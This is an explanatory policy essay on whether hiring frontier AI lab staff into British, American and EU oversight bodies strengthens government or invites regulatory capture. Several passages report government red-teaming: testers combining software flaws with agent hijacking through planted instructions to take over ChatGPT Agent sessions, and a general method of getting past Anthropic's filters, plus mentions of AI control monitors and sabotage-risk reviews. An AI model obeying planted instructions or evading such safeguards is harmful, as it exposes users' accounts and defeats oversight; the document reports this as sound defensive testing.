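# Does Hiring AI Experts from Industry Strengthen Government or Enable Regulatory Capture?

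## What is the dispute about?

Since 2023, Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to test or supervise the most capable AI models. These models are made by a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their current and former staff have much of the world's practical knowledge of how to build and test such models. Governments that want this knowledge in-house often hire from the companies they oversee, and the companies also hire government officials. The dispute is about whether this movement of people makes the state better at its job or leads it to favour the industry's interests.

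In 2026 two governments treated experience at frontier AI labs in opposite ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents its staff's experience at these labs as a strength. In mid-2026 its website introduced its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as the former leader of OpenAI's governance team, and said that its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the US testing center in April 2026 after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided on a different direction. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection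 concerned only Anthropic, so the episode is not a clear example of concern about industry hires in general.

### The two positions

Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI research institute Mila, that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies that governments want to regulate. Supporters of hiring from industry start from this point, which hardly anyone disputes. A regulator who does not understand the technology cannot ask critical questions about it and ends up accepting the company's description of its product. On this view, a former lab researcher working in government protects the state against industry influence because she can check company claims that her colleagues would otherwise have to trust.

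The British institute holds this position openly, and says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". Reiss (2014) objects to calling a close relationship between industry and regulator "capture", because doing so condemns the relationship from the start and hides what the public may gain from it. Even Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who study how capture might come about in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. Supporters can also argue that people who take a large pay cut to join the institute are not obvious agents of their old employers. Below its senior leaders the institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), many of its staff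 gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

Critics argue that hiring from industry can lead to capture even when everyone involved is honest. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the dominant technology companies that supply it are not disinterested. The article also argues that capture thrives where innovation is fast, industry knows much more than regulators, and resources are in few hands. AI meets all three conditions. Someone who has spent five years in a lab brings skills, but may also bring the lab's views on which risks are serious and how much testing is reasonable before a release, and may want to go back one day. A government could therefore hire very capable staff and still end up asking the same questions the companies would have asked.

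Von Knebel shares both this worry and the first one, and warns that public accountability suffers when private actors become the only judges of what regulators need to know. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a related concern among some American critics that officials could alter or mute the US center's findings in deference to the technology industry. A new reporting line to the White House prompted that concern, however, and a testing body can be independent of politicians without being independent of companies, or vice versa.

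Both camps accept that governments depend on AI companies for knowledge, but they disagree about how hiring from those companies changes that dependence. A new official reduces it if she can test claims that the government would otherwise have accepted. But if she tests them using assumptions she learned at the company, some of the dependence remains and becomes harder to see.

### State capacity and capture

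State capacity here means a government's ability to find out what AI systems can do, judge companies' claims independently and act on the result. Hiring a brilliant evaluator helps a great deal with the first two but does not help the government act. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, concluded in July 2026 that the UK institute had built world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and had little connection to regulatory action.

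Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through some particular mechanism. Under this definition, which follows the two-part test of Wei and colleagues, a government that makes bad AI policy without industry influence has not been captured, and neither has one that listens closely to OpenAI and ends up with a good rule. The bad outcome may lie in the content of the rules, their enforcement or the design of the institutions. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper shaped the modern theory, had in mind established firms that use regulation to keep rivals out, while Wei and colleagues also count successful industry pressure for rules that are too weak. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think that capture had already happened in US AI policy.

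Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulation must move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong, and evidence that policy shifted away from it towards the industry and that deliberate industry action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

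Carpenter and Moss illustrate the need for such a standard with a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would increasingly adopt the railroads' view as it got older. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

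Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent matters for the argument about hiring. Suppose a former lab researcher leaves a certain risk out of a government test because they sincerely believe, after years among colleagues who believed it too, that the risk is overblown. Since no company asked for this, it is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, however bad the result. Wei and colleagues treat shared assumptions and backgrounds as something that makes capture more likely, so their framework can accommodate the case, though they concede that this sort of influence is less clear-cut than the others. The looser definition makes accusations easier to make, but it suits the subject better because the stricter one excludes one of the most plausible worries about lab alumni. Neither definition settles what the public interest is, so a person who wants AI adopted quickly and a person who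 fears catastrophic misuse will judge the same light rule differently.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains from having it. In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. So a finding that lab alumni make an institute somewhat more favourable to industry would not show that the government should stop hiring them. The fair comparison is with the institute the government would have without them, which might have fewer people able to understand the results.

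Strong capture of a testing body is still easy enough to imagine. If official testing reassured the public about models that nobody had properly examined, it would be much like the arrangement Olney recommended to the railroads, and the public might well be better off with no official testing.

Influence can reach officials by several routes, and von Knebel's brief sorts them into three:

- Material capture works through rewards, such as campaign donations or the promise of a job. The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industry it oversees, belongs here when the prospect of a post affects an official's decisions.
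- Cultural capture works through shared identity, status or relationships. Officials come to see industry people as their own kind, defer to their standing, or feel loyal to them as friends.
- Informational capture arises when the regulator depends on the regulated companies for what it knows. The companies can then bury it in complex material or hand over only the evidence that suits them.

Hiring a researcher from an AI company may make cultural capture more likely, because of her friends and habits of thought, but informational capture less likely, because she can notice what a company has left out. Much of the disagreement comes from people who look at only one of these effects.

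### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is partly about what people bring with them from industry (skills, contacts, assumptions and sometimes shares in a former employer) and partly about what they hope for after government. A lab veteran who plans to stay in government until retirement raises only the first concern, but the second also applies to career civil servants who have never worked for a lab and would like to. The two concerns call for different remedies. A cooling-off period, a set time during which a person who changes sides may not do certain work, can limit what officials gain by leaving for industry, but it will not change the views someone formed there years ago.

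The remaining question is what the body they join has the power to do. Testing means running experiments on a model to see what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Advising means telling ministers, other agencies or the company itself what to do about the results. Enforcing means making a company comply and penalising it if it refuses. British ministers distinguish between these roles. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, assessing the safeguards on companies' models and suggesting mitigations. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, a minister said that the institute's understanding of models before their release complements the work of regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has enforcement functions of its own.

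Outsiders would find leniency much harder to spot in a tester than in an enforcer. A lenient enforcer lets violations pass or settles for small fines, while a lenient tester might skip an awkward experiment, soften the wording of a result or keep it from the public. Testers who can work only with a company's permission also have a reason to be tactful, because the company can withdraw that permission, whether or not any of them ever worked in industry.

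### The oversight bodies and their powers

The UK institute is a research organisation within the British government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests AI models before companies release them (pre-deployment testing). According to Narayan, it had tested over 30 models by April 2026. It has no regulatory power, and companies cooperate voluntarily. It is not entirely clear how much they share with it. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

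The AI Security Institute's position may change. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop among the gaps in British law.

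The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for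 a body that examines the same companies' products. The mandate gives it no power to compel companies to do anything. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director.

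Unlike the British and American bodies, the European AI Office has enforcement powers. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act of 2024. Through the Office, the Commission can demand documents from a model's developer and get access to the model to run its own evaluations. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines run up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, and the enforcement powers a year later. An official in Brussels who is lenient with a former employer could spare it a penalty that no one at the British or American body can impose.

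## What can people from AI companies do for a government that others cannot?

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI was so complicated that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British body that became the UK institute, quoted him in its first progress report that September. It replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with the pace of progress, so it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed".

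The taskforce justified hiring by arguing that governments need technical tests to manage the risks of frontier models, and that a neutral party has to develop them because companies would otherwise be assessing their own models. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived as chair in June 2023, the taskforce's parent department had about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join.

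Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total reached 50 after 11 weeks. The second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October and described persuading leading researchers to join as the Taskforce's hardest challenge. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, gave a total of 168 for January. The measure is crude because fifty people with three years each score the same as ten people with fifteen. It also did not require anyone to have worked for a frontier lab. The early recruits came from DeepMind and Microsoft, but also from the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety and an academic research center.

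### Why Geoffrey Irving moved

The institute's best-known recruit from industry was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and joined in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he thought research on making AI safe was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Most people at the labs meant well, he wrote, but the market pushed them to put speed before caution, and governments could help companies coordinate on something safer. He also expected to have more influence at the institute, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. On a more personal level, he was uneasy that safety research inside a lab also speeds up AI development, although he thought the trade-off was often justified.

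Two years later, after leaving the institute, Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that working in government had brought him close to national security staff, policymakers and other governments, which sometimes listen only to another government. He argued that many safety researchers at the labs should also move to government, because an additional researcher now adds less at a lab than in government.

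This argument is about where scarce researchers do the most good. It does not show that only a lab could have produced them, and Irving was recruiting for the institute when he first made it. He later became more doubtful that safety research needs a lab at all. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the research he cared about fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute in 2026, he called this "a bad take" and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that the work that does go most smoothly inside a company needs either reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models.

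### What each task requires

An oversight body's staff may need tacit knowledge of training large models, which people learn on the job and seldom write down. They may need general machine-learning research skill, which people can also acquire at universities and nonprofits. They may also need domain knowledge, for example of biology, hacking or intelligence work. Of these, only the tacit knowledge of training the most capable models is limited to labs and their former employees. Labs also have facts that skill cannot replace, such as how an unreleased model performs.

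| Task | Knowledge it mainly needs | What only lab staff and alumni have |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | Machine-learning research skill, domain knowledge | Little beyond a head start with the company's own models |
| Testing safeguards | Machine-learning research skill, domain knowledge | Little, if the company explains its defences |
| Reading a safety report | Machine-learning research skill | A sense of what the company would normally have measured |
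| Knowing what evidence to ask for | Familiarity with how a lab works | Much of it, unless the company volunteers it |
| Judging whether a fix is feasible | Tacit knowledge of training and running large models | Most of it |
| Anticipating the next models | Research skill, public evidence of trends | Plans and unpublished results |

A test that fails to draw out everything a model can do will make the model look safer than it is. To avoid this, testers give the model tools, vary their instructions and build software that lets it work through a task in steps. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said this closely resembles getting a model to do any corporate task well, except that the subject is biological weapons or cyberattacks. It still takes skilled people to adjust the set-up for each new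 model and to work out from the results whether it failed because it misunderstood the task or because it ran into a problem that a little more work would fix. Newer models also keep doing better when given more time on a task, so it is harder to know when testers have seen a model's best. AISI became good at this early. In May 2024, with just over 30 technical researchers, it ranked in the top three on a public benchmark for AI assistants, according to its *Our fourth progress report*.

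Testing safeguards means trying to get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The Star reports that Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team for this work, joined after Harvard and turned down a technology job in San Francisco. When the institute advertised for a related team in *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, it asked for at least one substantial research project on frontier language models and some professional programming experience. Domain knowledge matters as much, because somebody has to distinguish dangerous answers from those that only sound dangerous. Governments often have more of this knowledge than companies do. Anthropic describes its work on nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration as combining the government's domain expertise with industry's technical capabilities.

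Companies also publish risk reports and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. AISI's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listed reviewing these documents among the possible duties. It required scientists to have done hands-on research with language models and to be able to "poke holes in safety claims". For engineers, experience with very large models was only a useful extra.

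People outside both government and the labs already do this work. The testing nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR also obtained a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and assessed whether the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version mattered. During an earlier review, in 2025, METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times. This does not show that lab experience is unnecessary, because METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose co-founder Paul Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI.

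Omissions are harder to notice than bad arguments. A well-trained reader can see that an experiment does not support its conclusion, but she may not notice that an experiment is missing unless she knows the company usually runs it. Lab alumni are more likely to know this, and to know what to request. For instance, OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of the internal AI models that monitor its systems for misuse. A tester who did not know this reasoning existed could hardly have asked for it. Testers can also learn what to ask for through experiments. The institute runs them on open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, to find out how much access a tester needs to catch a given problem. Irving said the results inform its talks with the labs and sometimes lead to more access.

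The case for hiring lab alumni is strongest when a company says that a fix is impossible. Suppose the institute wants a company to retrain a filter before release, and the company replies that this would take three months. An official who has trained such filters may know that two weeks is enough, while one who has not must take the company's word or ask someone else. But judging such claims is also the task with the least public evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a dispute of this sort when describing its work with the two governments.

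Anticipating the next generation of AI depends less on inside knowledge than one might expect. In May 2024 the institute predicted that the next step would probably be AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and argued that technical experts in government could be especially valuable there. It based this forecast partly on the publicly known fact that the big developers were turning to agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was in use by July 2025. Lab staff do know more about models still in training, but they usually have to keep that knowledge confidential after they leave. Years in a lab do not make the future clear either. Irving, with about a decade in the field, said that anyone nearly certain that AI will or will not meet big obstacles is probably wrong.

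### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The US center's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how these skills combine. The product can operate a computer and use websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the center's staff understand how the system was built. When they later attacked the released version, they found two security flaws that OpenAI had not known about. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

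The center's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in OpenAI's design stood in the way. They then combined these traditional software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI follows. The combined attack worked about half the time. The staff used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

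This work may not have required people from a lab. OpenAI credits a team that combined cybersecurity with expertise in the security of AI agents, and NIST describes the center's scientists in similar terms. People can learn both skills outside frontier labs. OpenAI does not say where the testers had worked before, so some may have been lab alumni. But OpenAI's own staff had more lab experience than any government team could have, and they had missed the flaws. The center probably added a different combination of skills and the time to keep going after the first attack failed.

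Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a general method of getting past the company's filters. Anthropic responded by rebuilding the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, instead of blocking only that method.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, though the details are specific and AISI endorsed them. They also describe problems that the companies wanted to solve, since no company wants strangers taking over its users' accounts. These cases do not show whether a lab veteran or a security specialist would be better at pressing a company to accept a costly delay.

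### How quickly inside knowledge goes out of date

Where lab experience does help, the benefit may not last long. No one seems to have measured how quickly an ex-employee's knowledge loses its value, but how fast competitors catch up gives a rough idea. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If others can match a lab's results within a year, much of what was distinctive about its methods has probably spread or been replaced by then. This evidence is indirect, because a competitor can reach the same result by another method.

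During Irving's time at the institute, for example, it began research on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. No developer had such defences in place then, but by the time he left, both OpenAI and Anthropic were using control monitors. A researcher who left a lab in 2023 would never have worked with one there.

Defenders of industry hiring can reply that some knowledge lasts. How a company behaves in the weeks before a release and which teams review a model's safety probably change more slowly than training methods. Staff who constantly test new models also keep learning. Irving's advisory work shifted from about 80 percent on one specialised area to about 80 percent on broad advice across the institute's research teams. Broad advice depends more on judgment than on recent confidential information, though people can also acquire judgment outside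 a lab.

A government that wants current inside knowledge has to keep hiring. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which implies that they will leave. The faster their knowledge goes out of date, the more people have to move between the labs and the state, so building capacity this way speeds up the revolving door.

### Access and powers

Another objection is that access matters more than who has it. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the ability to switch off certain defences during tests. Anthropic shared details of its safeguards' design and live scores from its filters. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's work benefited from this access. The time available for testing matters too. Irving said that a collaboration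 with the two companies over the summer of 2025 found many more ways around their safeguards than a pre-release test of normal length could have.

On this view, a competent outsider with three months and the internal documents would find more than a famous lab veteran with three days and a chat window. That is probably right, but a government rarely has to choose between access and expertise. OpenAI attributes some of the institute's findings to the combination of the two, and testers with access still need to know which defence to switch off. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, similarly argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that governments need the ability to interpret how AI systems behave as well as rules for them.

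Expertise cannot make a company cooperate, though. The nonprofit METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that companies taking part in a pilot review could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, and could redact or anonymise whatever they had shared. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Officials at the British or American body may likewise be unable to get a document even when they know exactly which one to ask for.

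Irving said the voluntary system was working "decently well", because companies have made public commitments and get useful information in return. He conceded that time for testing was always something of a problem.

Advice can matter even without legal force. In his first days at the institute, Irving helped check that the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024, was technically correct. A lab veteran can help a government in this way, which matters because a vague promise is easy to keep. But Irving had left Google DeepMind only a few months earlier, and Google was among the companies that signed.

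Regulators with legal powers still need expertise. Staff at the European AI Office, for example, have to know which documents to demand and which changes to a model would work. Lab experience seems to help most with these two tasks, so a regulator with strong powers may have more use for lab alumni than a body that can only advise.

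## How might industry hires bring their former employers' views with them?

A researcher who learned at a frontier lab how long a filter takes to retrain also learned which risks her colleagues took seriously. She brings that technical knowledge into government, but her colleagues' views of risk come with her and can shape her decisions even if nobody has offered her a job or asked for a favour. This is cultural capture, the subject of Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to ProMarket, Kwak argued that before the crisis the financial industry had convinced American regulators that deregulation was good for the public.

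### Identity, status and friendship

Suppose a former lab researcher at a government testing body has two weeks to test her old employer's new model. Shared identity could affect how she plans the tests. She still thinks of herself as one of the people who build these systems, and she knows those people are careful. When she lists what might go wrong, she leaves out a failure that her old team always found far-fetched. Two weeks is too short to test everything, so no colleague objects, and the final report doesn't cover that failure because nobody tested for it.

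Research on Dutch financial supervisors gives this route some support. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, surveyed staff at two supervisory institutions. Those who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the sector, and supervisors who identified with it performed their tasks less well. In a later experiment, Veltrop and other researchers found that this identification led to lenient supervision. Experience in finance made supervisors more lenient indirectly, through this identification, and the effect was weaker among those with a strong professional identity as supervisors. A government might therefore be able to hire industry veterans safely if it helps them develop such an identity. That may be harder at AI testing bodies, which are only a few years old and where some staff see their job as a tour of duty.

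Deference to status could affect how testers interpret their results. Suppose a young tester gets the model to give a dangerous answer in one attempt out of ten. A celebrated researcher, who may work at the company or in his own office, tells him that the result comes from a mistake in his set-up. He can't prove otherwise in the days he has left, so he drops it. She may well be right, but the question should have been settled by another experiment rather than by her reputation.

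Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how companies use status. One said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as "old" and praise "the builders", who they say know AI too well to fear it. Another said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Hiring from the labs could weaken this effect, because an institute with its own famous researchers has less reason to be in awe of a company's. But its other civil servants may defer to those researchers instead.

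Friendship could affect how testers word a finding. For example, a tester who used to work at a lab might call a former teammate there to ask why a safeguard failed. If he says a fix is coming and asks her to mention it in the report, she might soften the sentence, since the request is reasonable. A company where she knows nobody would get the harsher wording, and the people the flaw might harm would have no similar chance to influence it. But the same friend might also send her an internal document that a formal request would never have produced, which matters to a testing body that cannot compel companies to hand anything over.

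All these decisions also have innocent explanations, which makes cultural capture very hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions have more than enough causes without culture and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find.

### Shares in a former employer

Shares are an ordinary financial interest, but they too can influence an official without any promise from the company. An official who has kept shares in her old lab loses money if a critical finding delays its next product. She could protect their value without intending to, by asking for one more check before publishing bad results but none before publishing good ones. Shares in one lab also give her a reason to be hard on its competitors, so a record of severe findings would not prove she was neutral.

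The sums at stake may be growing. In September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A damaging government finding shortly before such a sale could cost shareholders a lot of money. Still, this is the easiest of these influences to deal with, because an official can declare and sell her shares, which she cannot do with her habits of thought.

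### Tests and thresholds from the labs

The labs wrote their own safety rules before most governments had anyone who could judge those rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to safety levels modelled on those for biological laboratories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The core of these policies is the if-then commitment, in which a company commits to adding certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level.

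A new government body has good reasons to borrow from these frameworks. The categories already exist, its recruits from the labs know them, and using them makes its results easy to compare with the companies' results. The staff then build tests for those categories and report that a model falls below the threshold. A minister takes this to mean that the model is safe enough and does nothing more. But nobody in government has decided where the threshold should be, and the staff haven't tested for harms outside those categories.

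One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that announcements of such policies "essentially set the agenda for regulation". Another complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, even though it is not even a sliver of the problems AI creates. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use evaluations to steer governments towards voluntary standards. Companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to support their own commitments but too new to support a law. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, cited the "nascency" of the science of evaluation as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Governments then fund institutes to improve the science,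 and the institutes' work makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy. Yew and Judge fear that the institutes could end up persuading the public that this private system is enough.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests protect no one, or show that any official chose a weaker test because of a previous job. An immature science is also a real reason not to write detailed rules yet, but it becomes a poor excuse if nobody will say what evidence would be enough to start writing them.

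Governments can adopt the labs' categories without hiring anyone from a lab, because the labs publish their frameworks. A career official with no alternative to work from may copy a threshold more faithfully than someone who helped to set it and remembers that it was a rough guess. Yew and Judge themselves say that technical expertise remains important for judging industry's claims. Lab alumni could therefore either spread the labs' assumptions within government or be the first to question them.

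### What 17 experts said

Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which channels of influence matter most in US AI policy. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. They found respondents through relevant employers, lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and people they knew, and deliberately invited people of varied backgrounds and ideologies. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five were with people in academia or research, and ten were with people in civil society, including four in Europe. The interviewer showed respondents a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant.

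| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems, measures or types of rule | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and public hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information from officials or choosing what they see | 9 |
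| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to technical standing or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials or the public | 7 |

The revolving door was not among the top six. Experts called it pervasive in Congress, but some did not think it was a major issue in AI policy yet. None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in finance. This is only limited reassurance, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI at the time, so there were hardly any AI regulators who could have identified with the industry.

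Interviews can reveal dinners, favours and tactics that leave no public record. The former congressional staffer, for instance, said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer also said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Wei and colleagues report this remark while discussing technical staff whose posts industry pays for, but it applies to hiring more widely. It fits both the supporters' view that experts screen out unworkable rules and the critics' view that they bring in industry's idea of what is workable. Wei and colleagues accept that more moderate rules are sometimes better.

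The counts show how many respondents thought a channel important, but not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. The sample was small and not random, the table may have prompted some answers, and the study left out ways industry influence might benefit the public. No respondent was listed as working at a government testing body, so the interviews provide little evidence about what lab alumni do once they work in one.

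### What 100 news articles show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and searched 100 news articles for them. They found 249 instances, of which ten (4 percent) concerned the revolving door. Six of the ten were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, two American and two British, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

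These figures depend heavily on the choice of articles. Seventy-five came from Reuters coverage of the global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act between 2023 and 2025. The researchers had collected the other 25 because they concerned capture. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of those 25 articles but in only 5 percent of the Reuters articles.

Even a perfect sample of press coverage would not measure how industry hires affect policy. Reporters write about well-known people who move between industry and government, but seldom about a mid-level tester who leaves a lab for a ministry. Stories about an appointment also usually appear before the new official has decided anything. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare the official's later decisions with similar decisions by colleagues without industry ties. Birhane and colleagues say that their study is descriptive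 and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat corporate influence on AI regulation as an emergency, which is a stronger claim than their counts can support.

Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They resolved the differences by discussion, but another team might have reached different totals. The list of mechanisms also has no entry for friendship, deference or shared identity, so the low figure for the revolving door does not mean that cultural capture is rare.

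Birhane and colleagues identify the claim that lawmakers do not understand the technology as one of industry's arguments. Companies use it to resist rules, and governments use much the same point to justify hiring from companies. The claim can be true even if it serves the companies' interests.

### Does a focus on catastrophe suit the labs?

Critics worry most that lab alumni might bring with them the view that the important risks are catastrophes and threats to national security. They say this view suits the labs because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from harms that AI causes today, such as discrimination. In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, treats the US center's 2024 testing agreements with companies such as Anthropic as a sign that the government had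 agreed to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the use of national security to justify fewer safeguards. He argues that security calls for stronger rules, but that many policymakers are so afraid of losing a race with a rival country that they remove any rule that might slow their own companies down.

Some evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe does not crowd out concern about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which political scientists showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. However,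 the experiments measured public concern, while a testing body must also divide a fixed number of staff among risks. An evaluator who spends a month on biological weapons cannot spend that month on discrimination in hiring, even if she cares about both.

People who worry about catastrophe also don't always want what the labs want. The AI Now Institute describes SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm, as a narrow measure that would have required basic documentation and review from the largest companies. Large parts of the industry fought it. The institute takes this as proof that companies welcome oversight only until it binds them, but it also shows that the bill's supporters wanted stricter rules than much of the industry would accept.

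People have likewise cited national security to argue both for fewer rules, for fear of losing a race to China, and for more rules, for fear of hackers. When the US center dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the same administration was close to panic over what a new model could do to computer systems, and the center was to review models.

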